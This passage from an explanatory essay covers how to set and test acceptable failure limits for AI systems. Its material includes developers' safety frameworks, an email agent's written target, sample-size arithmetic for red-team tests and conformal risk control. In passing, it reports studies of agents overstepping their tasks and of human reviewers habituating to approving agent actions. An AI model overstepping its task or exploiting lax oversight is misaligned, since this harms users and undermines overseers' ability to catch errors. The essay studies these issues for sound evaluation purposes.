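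Until such evidence exists, an organisation that uses a panel should publish the answers members gave privately before and after the discussion. A target of 0.5% should be interpreted differently depending on whether most members moved to it after learning how thefts happen or two confident people persuaded the rest to compromise.

### What AI developers do

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% if a framework doesn't mention something to 100% if it handles it as well as possible. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit, and took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

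The frameworks scored poorly on setting a risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. Meta's scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI's at 16% and xAI's at 13%. The other nine scored below 10%.

| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Companies scoring 0% |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the unacceptable harm for each type of risk | 75% (Meta) | 0 of 12 |
| A probability attached to that harm | 10% (Meta, OpenAI and Magic) | 9 of 12 |
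| A tolerance that combines a measured severity with a probability | 0% | 12 of 12 |
| Public consultation or guidance from regulators on the tolerance | 10% (Google DeepMind) | 11 of 12 |
| Reasons for departing from other industries' norms | 0% | 12 of 12 |

Several companies describe the harm they want to prevent without saying what probability of it they would accept. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company could use either definition whether it accepted a 1% chance of such a disaster or a one-in-a-billion chance.

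Even these low scores on consultation overstate how much the public was consulted. Google DeepMind received its 10% for referring to high-quality research and to information from industry forums, neither of which amounts to asking the public.

Some frameworks also tie the acceptable risk to what competitors do. Anthropic's framework allowed the company to consider weaker safeguards if another developer had released a similarly dangerous system without equivalent protection, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic promised that if it did this, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. This may be reasonable for one company, but people who accepted a certain level of risk haven't agreed to a higher one because another developer was careless. If several companies follow the same reasoning, the total risk can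 rise while each keeps to its own policy.

Stelling and colleagues judged only what the frameworks commit companies to, so a company that scored 0% may still have consulted people. They deliberately set an ambitious standard and acknowledge that other evaluators might give different scores. They also assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. But the public can't learn what risk it is being asked to bear from a tolerance that a company doesn't publish.

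### What official guidance requires

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers should apply criteria for accepting risks and add a safety margin under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. The margin should cover later improvements in a system's abilities, tests that fail to reveal what it can do, and safeguards that people get around. The code also suggests ways to present risk estimates, including a range of probabilities combined with a range of financial damage.

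Such a margin allows for the possibility that the real risk is higher than the estimate, but it can't replace public consent. If the public would accept 0.1% and a developer chooses 1%, a margin that lowers the developer's working limit to 0.5% still leaves it at five times what the public would accept.

California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but it may also make them reluctant to promise anything precise. In aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, so a manufacturer can't avoid a strict limit by making vague promises. Levy and Perl want a public authority to do the same for AI.

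*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions proposals for public input into risk limits, such as panels of different groups with a stake in AI. Those groups will disagree, and someone will have to decide how much each answer counts. A developer could survey users and bystanders and publish the share of each group that would accept each level of risk. It could then state which level it has chosen and what it offers the people who would have refused it.

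## Writing a target that a system can be tested against

Two testers can apply the same agreed limit to the same system and reach opposite verdicts. If the limit is one wrong message in 500, one tester might count a message copied to an extra person as wrong and the other might not. One might also test 200 messages and the other 20,000. A usable target specifies such details in writing before testing starts.

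Suppose an office of 20 people, who each send 50 messages a week, adopts the limit from the invented survey of email users. Its target might read:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Failure | A message goes to anyone the user didn't mean to write to, including by copy. A message that the agent hands back unsent doesn't count. |
| Unit of use | One message that the agent sends without a human check |
| Conditions | Routine email from this office, with the present model, instructions and tools |
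| Limit | One wrong message in 500 |
| Confidence | 95%. The agent passes if it misdirects at most 3 of 3,900 test messages. Testers draw these at random from last year's email, with at most one from each conversation. |
| Review | After any change of model, instructions, tools or type of work; after 15 wrong messages in four weeks; after any message that exposes a client's confidential file; and otherwise once a year |
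| Owner | The office manager, who can switch off automatic sending |

Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a guide to reliability targets for online services, explains that a target needs an owner with the power to trade reliability against new features. The engineers responsible should also agree in advance that the system can meet the target.

Google turns each target into an error budget, the number of failures it allows in a given period. A service with a 99.9% target and 3 million requests in four weeks has a budget of 3,000 errors. The office sends 4,000 messages in four weeks, so its budget is 8. It shouldn't call a review at the ninth failure, because an agent that fails at exactly the allowed rate on average would exceed 8 in about 41% of four-week periods. If the office called a review at 15 failures instead, it would review that agent in fewer than 2% of periods, and an agent that failed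 twice as often in 63%.

The office also has to decide how to find the failures. Google warns that a server's own log doesn't record requests that never reach the server. If the office counts only complaints, it will likewise miss wrong messages that nobody reports, so somebody should check a random sample of messages.

### Confidence is a second number

A test covers only some uses, so an unreliable system can pass by luck. If a system fails independently with probability p, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

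n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

If a system has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons, who might otherwise take a short run of successful operations as proof of safety. After 30 operations without a complication, the true complication rate could still be about 10%.

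| Limit | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 500 | 1,497 | 2,301 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. One widely used test, AdvBench, has 520 harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers, the test shows only that its rate of harmful answers is probably below 1 in 174. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would give no harmful answers on the test 59% of the time.

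Allowing no failures keeps a test short but rejects many good systems. An agent that misdirects one message in 2,000, a quarter of the rate the office allows, has only a 47% chance of passing a 1,500-message test with no failures allowed, compared with 87% for the longer test in the written target. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the test lengths for a 5% failure limit at 90% confidence: 45 trials if none fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do. Testers have to choose the length and the number of permitted failures beforehand. If they repeat the 45-trial test until no trial fails, a system exactly at the 5% limit has a 65% chance of passing within ten attempts.

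A confidence of 95% means that a system at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, not that 95% of the systems that pass are good enough. Suppose developers submit 100 agents, of which 90 fail slightly more often than the limit allows and 10 never fail. All 10 good agents will pass, along with four or five of the bad ones, so nearly a third of the approved agents will be bad.

The surveys about credit scores and self-driving cars asked how many failures people would accept, but not how sure they wanted to be that a system met the limit. Engineers usually choose 95% confidence out of habit, but the choice is a value judgement, because requiring more confidence keeps out more bad systems and delays more good ones. Kaur derives the evidence needed from how much worse it is to approve an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If a regulator thinks the first mistake is 100 times as bad as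 the second, and considers harm rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 equally likely, she should demand 92,097 trials without harm.

Lay people could answer a more concrete version of the question: "Of every 100 agents that fail slightly too often, five will pass this test by luck. If the test were 50% longer, only one would pass, but you would wait longer for good agents. Which test would you choose?"

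### Dependent trials and changed conditions

All these numbers assume independent trials. If an agent confuses two clients called Kim, it may do so in every message to either of them, and a hundred such messages reveal little more than one. A common correction divides the number of trials n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of trials in each related group and ρ is the correlation within groups. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) collected 8,830 responses from AI models, but they came from the same 350 prompts. With a correlation of 0.171, they were worth about 1,716 independent responses. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a test set with 17,942 items built from nine sentences.

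If 30,000 trials without a failure come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they give about as much evidence as 8,800 independent trials. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then roughly 1 in 2,900 instead of 1 in 10,000. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate and prefers a statistical model of the groups. She also points out that an expert who tries a hundred attacks, each based on the last, has run one trial.

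An unclear unit of measurement causes a similar problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report that its model Claude 2 gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 test prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been harmful. The rate per response matters to users because they receive individual responses, and it could be from 0.24% to 1.2%.

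A test also covers only the kind of work it sampled. If the office starts using its agent for legal correspondence, where several people at one firm share a surname, results from 3,900 routine messages are weak evidence of how often the agent will fail there. The written target therefore lists a new type of work as a reason for review.

### Separating the limit from the test

Levy and Perl's *Bounding the Black Box* proposes that a public authority set the range of variations in which the system has to work, ε, and the acceptable failure probability, δ. For a car's emergency braking system, ε might include glare and scratches on the camera lens. The paper compares δ to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents society accepts for the sake of mobility. Developers then test against numbers they can't loosen after seeing the results.

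The test needs no access to the system's internal workings. For pedestrian detection, it goes as follows:

1. Testers draw a random sample of pedestrian images that the system classifies correctly.
2. They make many altered copies of each image, within ε.
3. For each copy, they record the system's highest confidence in any wrong answer.
4. They check whether these scores follow a bell curve, and transform them if they don't.
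5. From the curve, they calculate the probability that a wrong answer's confidence is high enough to count as a failure.
6. They average this probability over all the images and add a margin for sampling error, using a formula called Hoeffding's inequality.

The system gets a certificate if the total is no higher than δ. The developer has to repeat the test after any material change to the system or its use.

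The bell curve lets testers estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in the sample, but the estimate depends on the curve being accurate at its extreme end. Levy and Perl cite checks in which estimates came within one percentage point of exact calculations. In one check, involving typing errors, the largest gap was 0.17 points. A gap of that size is acceptable for a limit of 10%, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a limit of one in a billion.

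Their braking example, which they present as a proof of concept without measured results, sets a limit of one in a billion per operating hour. They say that developers can calculate the sample size in advance but don't give it. For 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10^18 images, even if the estimated failure rate is zero. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. The zero-failure formula would require 4.6 billion trials without a failure. The example also states its limit per hour, while the test gives a probability per altered image. Because testers start from correctly classified images, the test doesn't count pedestrians whom the system misses in ordinary images.

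Levy and Perl also acknowledge that language models' scores often don't follow a bell curve when the input contains typing errors, which invalidates the formal guarantee. The certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside ε, and they call for public deliberation on δ without specifying how to conduct it. Still, an authority could set δ in this way and have developers use a simpler test, such as counting failures in independent trials.

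### Conformal risk control

Some methods adjust a system to meet a chosen error level instead of only checking whether it does. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe one that works with almost any model. Suppose the email agent scores how sure it is of each recipient, and asks the user before sending anything that scores below a cut-off. The office could set the cut-off like this:

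1. It chooses an error level, α, of 0.2%, or one in 500.
2. It has the agent address 2,000 past messages, without sending them, and compares the results with the right recipients.
3. For each possible cut-off, it counts the wrong messages, k, that the agent would have sent without asking. Raising the cut-off can only reduce k.
4. It picks the lowest cut-off for which (k + 1)/(2,000 + 1) is at most α. Here k can be 3, because 4/2,001 is just under 0.2%.
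5. The agent uses that cut-off for new messages.

The general condition is

(n × R + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of past cases, R is their average loss and B is the largest possible loss. Adding B treats the next case as if it will go as badly as possible. Because the loss can be a matter of degree, the method can also limit the share of a tumour that a system misses.

The guarantee holds only if a more cautious setting never increases the loss and the most cautious setting meets the limit. The past and new cases must also be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. When conditions change, the guarantee can fail. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated AI models to give sets of answers that would include the right one 90% of the time. After the models were shown other models unanimously giving a wrong answer, the figure fell to 73.9%.

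Even when every condition holds, α limits only an average. Suppose nine messages in ten go to people with distinctive names, and the agent misdirects 0.1% of them. The rest go to people who share a name with another contact, and the agent misdirects 1.1% of those. The overall rate is 0.2%, as promised, but the rate for shared names is more than five times as high. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found the same pattern in predictions about Alzheimer's disease: a guarantee held on average but failed for high-risk patients. Developers can set separate guarantees for known groups if they have enough data on each.

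The guarantee is also an average over all the samples of past messages the office might have drawn. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps in the gut, with α set to allow 10% of the polyp to be missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so some splits must have gone over 10%. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes a stricter version that takes the required confidence as a second input. For the office's limit at 95% confidence, its formula requires about 7,000 past messages even if none goes wrong, compared with 499 for the basic method.

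The basic method's unit of use is a message of any kind, including those the agent asks about, but the written target covers only messages it sends unchecked. If the agent asks about 20% of messages, one failure in 500 overall is one in 400 of those it sends unchecked. To keep failures to one in 500 unchecked messages, the office would have to set α at 0.16%.

### How people understand and choose the error level

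A lay user can easily read "at most one in 500" as a promise about each message. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that even researchers make this mistake, sometimes describing average guarantees as "personalized". In *EUCA* (2021), a study of how lay people use explanations of AI, almost all participants understood an error rate, but only a few noticed that it described the whole system rather than their own case. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), some people took a chatbot's confidence score as the probability that its answer was right, some as agreement among its sources, and some as a sign that it had already checked the answer.

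These two user studies tested error rates and confidence scores, not a conformal guarantee. Researchers could test such a guarantee by telling people the email agent's limit and asking whether a message to one of the two Kims carries a higher, lower or equal risk.

Less is known about how people would choose α. Hullman and colleagues call for ways to elicit such preferences, and suggest that users may care about other things more than the guarantee. In practice, researchers sometimes choose α for convenience. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* set α at 20% for predicting whether lung cancer patients would respond to treatment, because a stricter level would have left many more patients with the answer "either". That is a sensible reason for a small study, but it doesn't show what error rate patients would accept.

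*Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (2025) reverses the procedure by calculating the risk of each available setting and showing the decision maker the trade-offs. The office could tell its staff that the agent would misdirect one message in 100 if it asks about 5% of them, one in 500 if it asks about 20%, or one in 2,000 if it asks about half.

### Changing the target after use

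Google advises that a first target needn't be right as long as there is a process for improving it, but warns that customers come to expect whatever performance they get. If the agent misdirects only one message in 5,000 for a year, staff may stop checking its work and come to find one in 500 unacceptable. That would be reasonable, because errors do more harm when nobody catches them.

Requests for a laxer limit are harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code written by AI agents had an approval rate 14.5 percentage points higher in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Easier work or general leniency is an unlikely explanation, because the rise followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date, the submissions didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period. But approval rates alone can't show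 whether reviewers became careless or learned that the agents deserved more trust.

People's settings are no better as evidence of what they want. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that some users let agents do everything without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. People's approvals can also be a poor guide, even when they haven't had months to get into the habit of approving. In an experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who decided case by case approved 40% of the actions in which an agent overstepped its task.

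To check for habituation more directly, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting wrong proposals among the real ones and blocking them before they take effect. Suppose Anna caught 18 of 20 planted errors in her first three months and now asks for a laxer limit. If she still catches 17, she is probably drawing on experience. If she catches only 8, the office should first find out why she is checking less carefully. The agent may be asking her too often.

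After a failure, people may want a stricter limit. But if an agent gets one message in 500 wrong, someone who sends 50 a week has a 63% chance of at least one failure in the first ten weeks, so a single failure is no sign that the agent is worse than promised. If the limit were one in 10,000, a failure among the first 50 messages would be such a sign, because it would have only a 0.5% chance of happening in an agent that met the limit.

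Someone can also learn from a single incident how bad a failure is. Anna's limit of 12.5% a week implied that a wrong message was about as bad as losing 16 hours of work. If the first wrong message takes her 40 hours to fix, the same reasoning gives a limit of 2/40, or 5%. The office can ask her whether she has changed her mind about how often the agent fails, how much harm a failure does or how much time the agent saves. If she can't name any of these, it should ask again a month later. Her reaction may partly reflect how sure the agent seemed, since *When Should I Trust This?* found that trust fell most sharply after errors the chatbot presented with high confidence.

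If asked to tighten a limit, the office can reasonably do so at once and reconsider after a month, because a mistake would mean some unnecessary checking. Before loosening one, it should wait for the results of the planted errors and a second answer from the user. But a tighter limit makes the agent ask more often, and software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests without much care. If Anna stops reading the agent's requests, a tighter limit could let more wrong messages through.
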